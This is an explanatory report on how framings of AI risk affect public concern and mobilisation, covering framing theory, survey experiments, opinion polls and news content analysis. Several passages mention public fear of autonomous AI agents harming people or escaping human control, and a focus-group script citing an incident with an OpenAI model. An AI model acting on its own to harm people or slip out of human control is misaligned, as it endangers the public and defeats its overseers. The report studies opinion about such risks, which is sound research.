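# How public framings of AI risk shape concern and mobilisation

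## What is a framing of AI risk, and how can its effect be measured?

Public debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) covers harms of very different kinds and scales. Some people warn that automation will take workers' jobs, or that chatbots are bad for children. Others warn that future systems could escape human control and cause human extinction. Researchers in communication and political science call each of these ways of presenting the issue a frame. Campaigners, companies and governments care about frames because the choice of frame may affect how much the public worries and whether people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that communication centred on extinction has not produced sustained mobilisation. To test a claim like this, researchers must first define a frame and specify which effect they are looking for.

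*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent in a text, so that the audience adopts a particular view. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. For example, the "cold war" frame in American news presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. A message about AI and jobs might likewise define the problem as unemployment, blame employers who automate too fast, call that unfair and propose a tax on robots. Many messages perform only one or two of these functions. Scholars of social movements add another, which is to give people a reason to join in. What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Somebody who reads only about the robot tax will not be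 weighing cheaper goods or better medicine.

Entman calls this kind of prominence in a text "salience". But pollsters use the word for an issue's rank among all the issues people care about, and that is what it means in the rest of this report.

### The same facts or different facts

In equivalence framing, the facts stay the same and only the wording changes. In the classic demonstration, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), students imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one; 72% took the certain option. Another group had the same choice described in terms of deaths, and only 22% took the certain option, under which 400 people would die. An AI version would compare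 responses to "a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction" and "a 90% chance that it does not".

In emphasis framing, speakers highlight different aspects of an issue, so audiences receive different information. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) used this kind of framing in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that presented AI's environmental impact as either positive or negative. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) reports that about nine in ten frames in political framing experiments are emphasis frames. Nearly all the work on AI risk also uses emphasis framing, since it usually concerns which harm to talk about.

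Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar object that framing, understood this broadly, overlaps with persuasion and several other concepts. If a message about job loss worries people more than a message about extinction, the two audiences have learned different things, and ordinary persuasion by new facts may fully explain the difference. Brugman records the defence that politicians and journalists do not restrict themselves to logically equivalent wordings, so experiments that do will miss most of what they say. Even equivalent wordings may carry different information, because a speaker who says "two-thirds support it" rather than "one-third oppose it" hints at approval. The overlap with persuasion matters little to a campaigner choosing between leaflets, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know *why* a leaflet worked.

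Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came close to an equivalence test on AI, with funding from the US National Science Foundation and a South Korean government institute. They edited articles about language models (the systems behind chatbots) and recommendation systems into two versions, one with human-like language, in which models "think" and "make decisions", and one that described the same mechanisms plainly. Across 718 readers, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on twelve of thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. A further 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, and afterwards had a markedly worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Substance therefore seems to have mattered more than wording, although the 97 had no control group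 of their own. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which could explain some of the drop in confidence.

### The main frames of AI risk

| Frame | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Extinction | "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity." |
| Misuse and weapons | Terrorists could use AI to design a biological weapon. |
| Jobs | "AI is likely to cause widespread job displacement and unemployment." |
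| Children and relationships | Children are growing attached to chatbots instead of to other people. |
| Bias | "Artificial intelligence (AI) amplifies society's biases." |
| Surveillance | AI lets governments and employers watch everyone all the time. |
| Environment and data centres | The new data centre will drain the wells and push up electricity bills. |
| Concentrated wealth and power | A few companies will take the gains from AI and make the rules for everyone else. |

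The quoted sentences on extinction and jobs are survey items from *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of political campaigning in the United States and Britain. The sentence on bias comes from *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) by the FrameWorks Institute, which researches how to communicate about social issues. The other quoted sentences are illustrations.

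The extinction frame also covers scenarios in which humanity survives but permanently loses control. Present-harm frames focus on damage that is already occurring or imminent, usually involving jobs, children, bias, surveillance or data centres. Misuse and concentrated power can fit either kind of frame, depending on whether the speaker describes current fraud or a future dictatorship.

Most of these frames match fears that people volunteer. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), 330 Americans described their fears in their own words, and the themes included lost jobs, irresponsible use, uncontrollable AI, bias, privacy and weaker social ties. Data centres were not among the themes, each of which needed at least ten people. By the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious was putting data centres near the top of a test script, so a list of frames can become outdated. Engagious' *Topline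 AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) includes the script, which also shows how campaigners mix frames. It moves from current problems such as jobs and privacy, through emerging ones, to catastrophe, and ends with a list of regulations. If a script like that tests well, the result cannot be attributed to any single frame.

### From concern to action

A frame can affect people at several levels, ordered roughly from attitudes to action. The first two are concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about a named risk, and salience, which is how high the issue ranks among everything else on their minds. Next come support for a policy, stated intention to act, and observable action, such as signing a real petition.

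For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 about automation, AI and work. The Province of Bolzano in Italy funded the research.

- **Concern.** Of the 3,304 people who had read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Strictly this is a gloomy expectation, and a person can hold it without worrying much.
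- **Salience.** The evidence here is indirect: AI hardly featured in party platforms or in parties' social media. A direct measure would ask people to name the most important issues facing their country and count how many said AI.
- **Policy support.** In the same group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.
- **Intention.** Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they intended to sign a petition on the website Change.org.
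- **Action.** About 3% of the sample signed.

Roughly one in fourteen of the people who promised to sign a petition did so. Respondents could choose among three petitions, and not every signature was a protest against AI. Of those who signed, 52% picked a balanced petition that combined support for the technology with protection for workers, 36% picked the pessimistic one, and 12% picked the optimistic one.

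The levels can also move in opposite directions. Battiston and colleagues found that a balanced political statement about AI's economic effects raised the share of respondents who wanted government intervention by 4.0 percentage points. But statements other than the purely pessimistic one lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Measuring only policy support would have made the balanced statement look successful.

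Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, distinguish what people think about AI from what they feel and what they do. In a database of about 1,800 survey questions, they found that the vast majority were about what people think. Different opinions about AI also need separate questions. The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has separate items on whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society and whether it requires regulation, so respondents can say they see little danger but still want regulation.

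### What each method can show

A poll with a good sample shows how common a concern is, and repeating the poll shows whether the concern is growing. Dreksler and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. Results also depend on which concerns the pollster asks about. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which runs online studies, surveyed 403 people using a fixed list of AI concerns. Respondents could not choose the effects of data centres on local communities because the list omitted that concern, as Clearer Thinking acknowledges in its write-up. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* combines job loss, loss of control, military escalation and existential threat into one measure of perceived risk, so a high score does not show which of these risks people fear. A poll alone also cannot establish that a message caused a concern, because people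 who are already worried may read more about AI.

Content analysis, the systematic sorting of texts, shows who uses which frames. Language models now do much of the sorting. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used two models to classify 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, drawn from 364 episode-speaker pairs, by topic and attitude. One speaker said that current systems suffer more from poor reliability and human misuse than from excessive capability. The models classified this remark as optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about safety, a distinction that a simple count of positive and negative statements would have missed. Content analysis cannot show whether the audience believed what the speakers or writers said. Entman pointed out in 1993 that a frame researchers detect in a text may have no influence on its readers, who bring their own ideas to it.

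Focus groups are good for finding out why an argument fails. In July and August 2026, Engagious played messages to groups of liberal and conservative men and women in dial tests, in which participants register their reactions as they listen. The claim that AI is making people dumber did not persuade participants because users did not think it was making *them* dumber. A survey might have recorded the low score but missed the reason. However, the findings include no numbers, and the script changed in several ways between the two rounds. The second version added a real incident involving an OpenAI model, dropped the warnings from technology executives, replaced "dumber" with "dehumanizing" and openly acknowledged that the subject sounds like science fiction. The firm credits the incident with a sizeable persuasive effect, which may well be right, but this design cannot separate the incident's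 effect from that of the other changes. One confident participant can also sway the others in any group discussion.

Surveying the same people before and after they receive a message gives better evidence of its effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard University event about a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development went on unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The attendees had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group of similar people who stayed away. Some of the rise may reflect the mood of the room or the effect of answering the same questions twice.

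Survey experiments deal with this by random assignment. If chance alone decides who reads which text, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, and a difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the texts. The experiments by FrameWorks Institute follow the usual pattern. The researchers assigned 7,867 American adults, from a panel of people who had signed up to take surveys, either to a short message that stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds or to a control group that read nothing. (They did this between July 2022 and March 2023, when many respondents had barely heard of ChatGPT, though the write-up dates from May 2026.)

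If the control group reads nothing, the measured effect of a message about AI bias includes the effect of being prompted to think about AI at all. To learn whether a message about bias works better than one about jobs, researchers have to compare the two directly. Even then, a text can change beliefs it wasn't meant to change. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines the assumption that altering one attribute of a scenario doesn't affect respondents' beliefs about the others. A paragraph about mass unemployment probably violates this assumption, since readers may also conclude that AI is far more capable than they had thought.

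### How to read a treatment effect

Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to read a message about AI and jobs, and another 1,000 to read nothing. Afterwards, 55% of those who read the message say they are concerned about AI, compared with 50% of those who didn't. The treatment effect is the difference, 5 percentage points.

Chance makes that figure uncertain. Its standard error, the typical size of the random variation, is √(0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. The message therefore probably had an effect, but the data fit an effect near zero about as well as one near ten points. With 250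 people per group, the interval would run from about −3.7 to 13.7 points, and the same 5-point difference would be weak evidence that the message had any effect.

About 50% of readers would have been concerned without the message, so it did not convince all of the 55% who were concerned after reading it. The 5-point difference is also a net figure. Perhaps the message made 8 readers in 100 concerned and 3 others unconcerned.

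Rankings of messages warrant particular caution. Suppose a second message, also with 1,000 readers, leaves 53% concerned, a 3-point effect with an interval that includes zero. The first message's effect is only 2 points larger, and the interval for that difference runs from about −2.4 to 6.4, so the experiment has not shown that either message is better. A press office might still announce that the first message "works" and the second does not, because only the second's interval includes zero. Best-worst ranking, in which people pick the strongest and weakest of several messages, orders the messages without showing that any of them changes minds. Testing many messages on many questions also produces false positives, since at the usual 5% threshold about one comparison in twenty will look significant even if there are no real differences.

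The units also need checking because they differ between studies. Battiston and colleagues report changes in the percentage of people who give a particular answer, while the FrameWorks Institute converts average agreement to a scale from 0 to 100. A five-point change on that scale could mean that everyone's answer shifted slightly without anyone switching between agreement and disagreement.

### Guessing the purpose, and being made to read

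The interval accounts only for chance. A long-standing worry is that respondents guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* by repeating five published experiments with more than 12,000 participants and telling some of them, chosen at random, what the study was about. On average, this did not change the results. Even offering money for the answer the researchers hoped for did not consistently produce the bias.

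In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately pushed participants towards particular responses in eleven standard tasks. Their bounds on the bias averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and they conclude that typical demand effects are probably modest. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, though, 0.13 standard deviations is about 6.5 percentage points, which is more than the whole effect in the example above. An ordinary survey applies much less pressure than these experiments did. A more recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. Good design includes showing each participant only one version of the text, which makes it harder to guess what the researchers expect than when people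 answer the same question before and after reading a frightening article.

A bigger difficulty is that experiments make people read the material, which they may not do in ordinary life. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, measured how much this matters, using newspaper stories about state politics in Tallahassee, Florida. They randomly divided 12,000 registered voters between a laboratory study and a study at home. In the laboratory, treated participants read four stories on a screen and answered questions immediately afterwards. At home, treated households received free Sunday papers containing the same stories, and participants were sent a questionnaire by post. Reading the stories in the laboratory cut the governor's approval from 32% to 23% and raised the share naming the state budget as the most important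 issue from 23% to 33%. At home, approval was 26% without the free papers and 27% with them, and the budget figure was 20% either way. The gap between the settings was largest on questions directly related to the stories. On most of the seventeen outcomes, neither setting produced a clear effect. Only 417 people came to the laboratory and 1,135 returned the postal survey, so the individual figures are rough.

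Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, found much the same on a national scale. Information about Medicare and immigration changed attitudes in survey experiments, while two real government announcements on those topics had no discernible effect except among people who had been exposed to the news. Limited exposure explains some of this difference. If a message moves its readers by 5 points and one person in ten reads it, opinion in the whole population moves by half a point, even before accounting for rival messages. Repetition might make effects larger outside experiments. Hou and colleagues point out that effects too small to detect after one sitting could build up over months of exposure, which an experiment with a single reading cannot detect.

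## What do people say worries them about AI?

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI worried them, and many were worried about human survival. In September, a national Quinnipiac University poll asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which headlines combined as 73%. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

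The poll also found strong support for regulation, with 86% wanting AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development and 9% opposed. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% chose innovation. These questions do mention a trade-off, but only a vague one, and respondents did not have to say what they would personally give up.

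An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found similar views. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation. People rated each goal separately, so the figures do not show which they would choose if two goals conflicted.

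Other September polls had similar results. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they preferred slowing development to stopping it. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same week, reports that about two-thirds see at least a moderate risk of this. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) takes its headline from a survey for The Economist on 18–21 September, in which Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the risks very serious. These polls all came soon after prominent warnings about rogue AI agents, so part of the worry may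 be a reaction to the news.

Demand for regulation is also high in Britain. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites figures of 89% who want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers and 15% who think there is already enough regulation. Stone's *UK AI Compass Report*, which used focus groups and a survey of 2,774 UK adults, concludes that the British public has already made up its mind about AI. That may be too strong, since a 2025 review of British and American polling by Dreksler and colleagues found that results varied between surveys and that many respondents were both positive and negative about AI.

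### How much the wording matters

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026 that asked for an overall view of AI in different ways. It excludes polls of online panels that anyone can join, because these can be very inaccurate. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel, it found 3%.

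In each of the five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap varied a great deal. The Annenberg figures come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania.

| Survey and question | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026, 3,488 adults: more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
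| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026: impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026, 1,397 adults: more harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | none offered | 34% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey, about two to one in Annenberg's and 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. The middle option accounts for some of the difference, because people with mixed views can choose it. But Annenberg offered a middle option too, and its ratio is much closer to Quinnipiac's than to Pew's. The word "excited" probably also matters, since someone can expect AI to do more good than harm without being excited about it. In the Gallup survey that Roser includes, which also had a middle answer, only 9% were positive. In the fifth survey, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and The Washington Post in October, 17% called AI "extremely bad"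 for society and 2% "extremely good".

Concern and excitement also overlap when pollsters ask about them separately. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. These figures total 115%, so at least 15% of respondents were both. About a week later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI. Only 47% ticked "concerned", while 54% ticked "cautious" and 38% "skeptical". The gap between 80% and 47% is unlikely to reflect a real drop in concern within a week, since ticking a word on a list is a different task from rating one's concern on a scale, and the two pollsters recruit their samples differently.

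Offering a "not sure" option can make opinion appear to change between polls. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were uncertain. In the October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% said "too fast", an apparent rise of 15 points, but almost everyone in that poll gave a definite answer. Among those in 2023 who had an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was 49 out of 81.5, or 60%, which reduces the rise to about 4 points.

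### Which harms worry people most

The most detailed recent ranking is also from Annenberg, which asked what impact AI would have on thirteen areas of life over the next ten years. It asked about seven in February and March 2026 and the other six in June and July, so small differences in rank mean little.

| Area | Expect a negative impact | Expect a positive impact |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% |
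| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 12% |
| Environment | 48% | 15% |
| Mental health | 48% | 17% |
| Creative arts | 43% | 22% |
| US competition with China | 43% | 5% |
| Education and skills | 40% | 29% |
| The economy | 38% | 19% |
| Household utility costs | 38% | 14% |
| Government services | 31% | 24% |
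| Medical research | 16% | 57% |

Medicine is the one area where optimists outnumber pessimists. Annenberg did not ask about extinction or loss of control, so its ranking cannot show where they would have placed. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes the Clearer Thinking study from October 2025, in which misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked clearly above the other worries on a list of sixteen. According to the forum post, a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, found that people worried most about AI replacing human relationships, and next about jobs. No single harm ranks first on every list, but threats to jobs and to reliable information rank high on most of these lists.

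People are also more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs in general than to fear for their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities in general, but 30% feared that it would make their own job obsolete (Government Technology, *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*, 2026). In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% of respondents were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut, and another 30% were not working, so about four in ten workers were worried. The Clearer Thinking participants had a similar outlook on AI in general, with 55% highly concerned about its effects on society and only 2.4% more worried about themselves than about society.

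In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed building an AI data centre in their community, most often citing electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). Annenberg found 61% opposed in the summer. Unlike most AI worries, a data centre has a specific location, and local people can try to stop it from being built.

When Quinnipiac's September poll asked people to choose, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity. The share who fear autonomous AI may be higher than 33%, because people in the larger group may fear it too, just less. The 73% from the same poll's survival question also should not be read as the share who fear a rogue AI, because the question did not specify how future AI systems might threaten humanity. A respondent thinking of terrorists with an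 AI-designed virus could truthfully answer "very concerned".

#### What people name without a list

Open questions let people name worries that a pollster's list leaves out, and don't remind them of worries they hadn't thought of. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on online polling of more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, found that two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave, in their own words, were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it and that there is too little control and regulation. Jobs were not among the main reasons, but the question was about safety, and few people would call a technology unsafe because it might put them out of work.

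Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and included an open question about the risks of AI more broadly. Among worried respondents who explained their worry, the most common answer, given by 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships. Few pollsters include this kind of worry in their lists. Annenberg's items on education and mental health come close, but neither quite covers people forgetting how to think or talk to each other.

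Catastrophe was not prominent in either set of answers, although "too little control" could cover anything from weak privacy law to an AI that nobody can switch off. Both sets date from 2025, before the warnings of 2026. The answers suggest that a large share of the 73% would not have brought up human survival if Quinnipiac had not asked about it. Their concern may still be sincere, just as a person who never mentions house fires may be worried about them when asked.

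### Is the worry growing?

Polls that repeat a question in the same words give the only safe answer.

| Question | Readings |
|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Fewer jobs over the next 20 years (Pew) | 64% (2024), 71% (2026) |
| More harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
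| Fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
| Own job obsolete (Quinnipiac) | 21% (April 2025), 30% (March 2026) |
| Negative impact on the US (Annenberg) | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Against new data centres in own area (Annenberg) | 49% (February–March 2026), 61% (June–July 2026) |

Many articles start Pew's series in 2021, when 37% were more concerned than excited about AI. The table leaves that year out because, as Roser points out, the 2021 question used the term "artificial intelligence computer programs" and opened with a definition. The share jumped between 2022 and 2023, reaching 52% in a sample of 11,201, as Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) reports, and has barely moved since. TechSpot (2026) accurately presents the latest 52% as a rise from 37% in 2021, but doesn't mention that nearly all of the rise had happened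 by the summer of 2023. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* reports a similar pattern in a separate series, with slightly different timing. Americans were more worried in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, but the later readings differed little.

Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that expectations of harm on Quinnipiac's question rose 11 points in under a year, while Pew's measure was nearly flat. One possible explanation is that people in Pew's middle category became gloomier without leaving it. Quinnipiac offers no middle category, so the same people would have had to change their answer. Expectations of harm did not rise between March and September 2026, even though the September poll followed alarming news about AI agents.

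Worries about specific harms have grown more clearly than general pessimism about AI. Pew and Quinnipiac both found that more people expect job losses. Annenberg's result on data centres is particularly solid because the same 1,241 Americans answered both times. Opposition to data centres rose by 11.8 points in four months (95% interval 6.9 to 16.6). Over the same period, the share expecting AI to harm the country changed by −2.4 points (95% interval −7.2 to 2.4), so there is no sign that general pessimism grew.

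### Has worry about loss of control halved?

Two accounts of Seismic's survey of more than 10,000 people differ on whether public concern about losing control of AI has fallen. According to the forum post, the survey found that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings of extinction became more common. Such a drop would matter a great deal to campaigners because it would make the warnings look useless or harmful. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, instead describe concern as "holding steady" at around 60%.

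The fall cannot have come from that survey alone, because Seismic questioned people only once, in June 2025. At least one of the two numbers must have come from elsewhere, and the post gives neither the earlier survey nor the wording of either question. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned about human survival and 38% were very concerned. Comparing the first number from one year's poll with the second from the next year's would make concern appear to have almost halved, even if nobody had changed their mind. Something like this may have happened with the 67% and the 36%, but that is a guess.

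The "steady" 60% is not a true trend either, because it relies on surveys that asked different questions of different populations. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the British government's technology department alongside Seismic's survey of Britain, the United States, France, Germany and Poland. Such comparisons can mislead by a wide margin. In 2023 alone, a Monmouth University poll found that 55% of American adults were worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, while a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 76% of voters believed it could eventually pose this threat.

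Still, 60% is far more plausible than 36%. Futurism reports a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 American adults in which 67% thought AI would have consequences beyond human control. The autumn 2026 polls also found majorities worried about the most extreme outcomes. The halving should be set aside unless someone finds two polls, taken at different times, that asked the same question. Concern about loss of control has not been shown to be steady either, and it may well have risen during 2026.

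### Why a worried public can rank AI low

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that when people in the five countries ranked important problems, AI came low, behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This is compatible with high levels of concern, because respondents can say they are "very concerned" about twenty separate issues, but have to prioritise when they rank them. Someone may fear that AI will threaten humanity one day and still give priority to paying this year's rent.

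AI also ranks behind other threats when people are asked about human extinction. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult US citizens to pick up to three likely causes. The top three answers were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%).

The answers about jobs suggest another reason. Most people expect AI to harm workers in general, but a much smaller share expect to be among them. People can easily acknowledge a danger to others at some unspecified date and still put off dealing with it. Of the 73% who expressed concern, half were only "somewhat" concerned.

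Some worry about AI may also be counted under other issues in these rankings. A truck driver who fears self-driving trucks might tell a pollster that the most important problem is unemployment, and a parent worried about chatbots might say mental health. Both issues outranked AI in Seismic's survey. A household that blames a data centre for its electricity bill might name the cost of living. AI could therefore influence quite a few votes despite its low rank, though the rank does mean that few people think of AI itself when they think about politics.

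Online searches give a rough check on polls because they do not depend on a pollster's categories. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through several well-publicised warnings, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until news stories in late August 2025 linked chatbots to suicides. Searches are an imperfect measure of importance, since people don't usually look up what they think they already understand.

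Seismic's ranking is from June 2025, and AI would probably rank higher now. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres were prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. But voters who put AI first still need a reason to prefer one candidate on AI, and in the AP-NORC poll few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling it.

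## Which stories about AI do the media tell, and do audiences take them up?

News coverage could affect public worry about AI in two ways. In agenda-setting, heavy coverage of a subject makes it seem important, whatever the articles say about it. Framing changes what people think of the subject. McCombs and Shaw named the first effect in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), after finding that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, gave most importance to the issues that the news covered most. The two effects can conflict. For example, a hundred cheerful articles about AI might lead a newspaper's readers to consider AI more important but fear it less.

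### How researchers count stories

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is a content analysis of 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles using a codebook, a list of 40 questions about each article, including which benefits and costs of AI it mentioned and whom it quoted. To check that the answers did not depend on which student read an article, the researchers compared the students' codes on part of the sample using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha generally exceeded 0.80, indicating high agreement.

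*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studies English-language news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Because hand coding is slow, a language model did most of the reading.

1. They searched a database of online news for 40 AI-related keywords, from January 2022 to October 2024, and found 921,057 links. Limiting these to a list of recognised news sites, which removed aggregators and press-release services, left 178,172. Many of those pages had disappeared or were behind paywalls, so the researchers could download only 31,252 articles.
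2. They read 300 articles and marked whether each described an effect of AI on people or society. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the same 300, and its answers were close enough to theirs that they let it sort the rest. It found effects, good or bad, in 20,935 articles.
3. GPT-4o then summarised every negative effect, producing a list of 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles. The researchers checked 50 articles and were satisfied with the summaries of 48.
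4. Finally, the model put each harm into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. The researchers again coded 300 cases by hand as a test.

They scored the model using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). F1 is high only when both are high. GPT-4o scored 0.82 in the second step and 0.90 in the fourth.

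Simple accuracy would be a poor substitute. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) tested a small Llama model on news about a disease outbreak. For a frame about global relations, the model agreed with the human coder on 81% of articles, but only 26% of the articles it labelled with that frame had it. Agreement was high mainly because most articles did not use the frame and the model correctly labelled many of them as not having it.

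Missing articles are probably a bigger problem for the study by Allaham and colleagues than the model's mistakes. The researchers could read fewer than one in five of the articles they wanted, and those came disproportionately from free sites.

### Business promise, present harms and extinction

For years, journalists covered AI largely as business news. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives. In the United States, *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found that five major papers discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks between 2009 and 2018.

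Fear of losing control of AI predates ChatGPT. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Fast and Horvitz (2017) found growing concern about it in 30 years of New York Times coverage, alongside hopes for benefits in healthcare and elsewhere.

Many people in the technology industry complain of relentless stories about killer robots. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen grants that such stories exist but cites a review of 30 studies, by Brause and colleagues, in which most of the research found largely positive coverage with an economic slant. Stories illustrated with the Terminator may be easier to remember than reports of product launches.

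By 2021–22 the tone was more mixed. Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits dominated in 46% of the 208 articles they studied and drawbacks in 37%. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. A quarter mentioned bias or inequality. Only five articles mentioned mass job loss, and only a few used the extinction frame.

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of articles about AI in the same three newspapers rose sharply. About 40% of the articles that Allaham and colleagues downloaded, which date from 2022 to 2024, reported at least one harm. Among the American articles that did so, 37% covered social, economic or environmental damage and 31% covered misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. An article could count in several categories.

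That study groups extinction with system failures and limitations, in a category that covers everything from the end of civilisation to a chatbot whose guardrails break easily. The category appeared in 20% of the American articles, so extinction alone must have appeared in fewer. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) counted existential risks separately in news from 27 countries, where they ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks.

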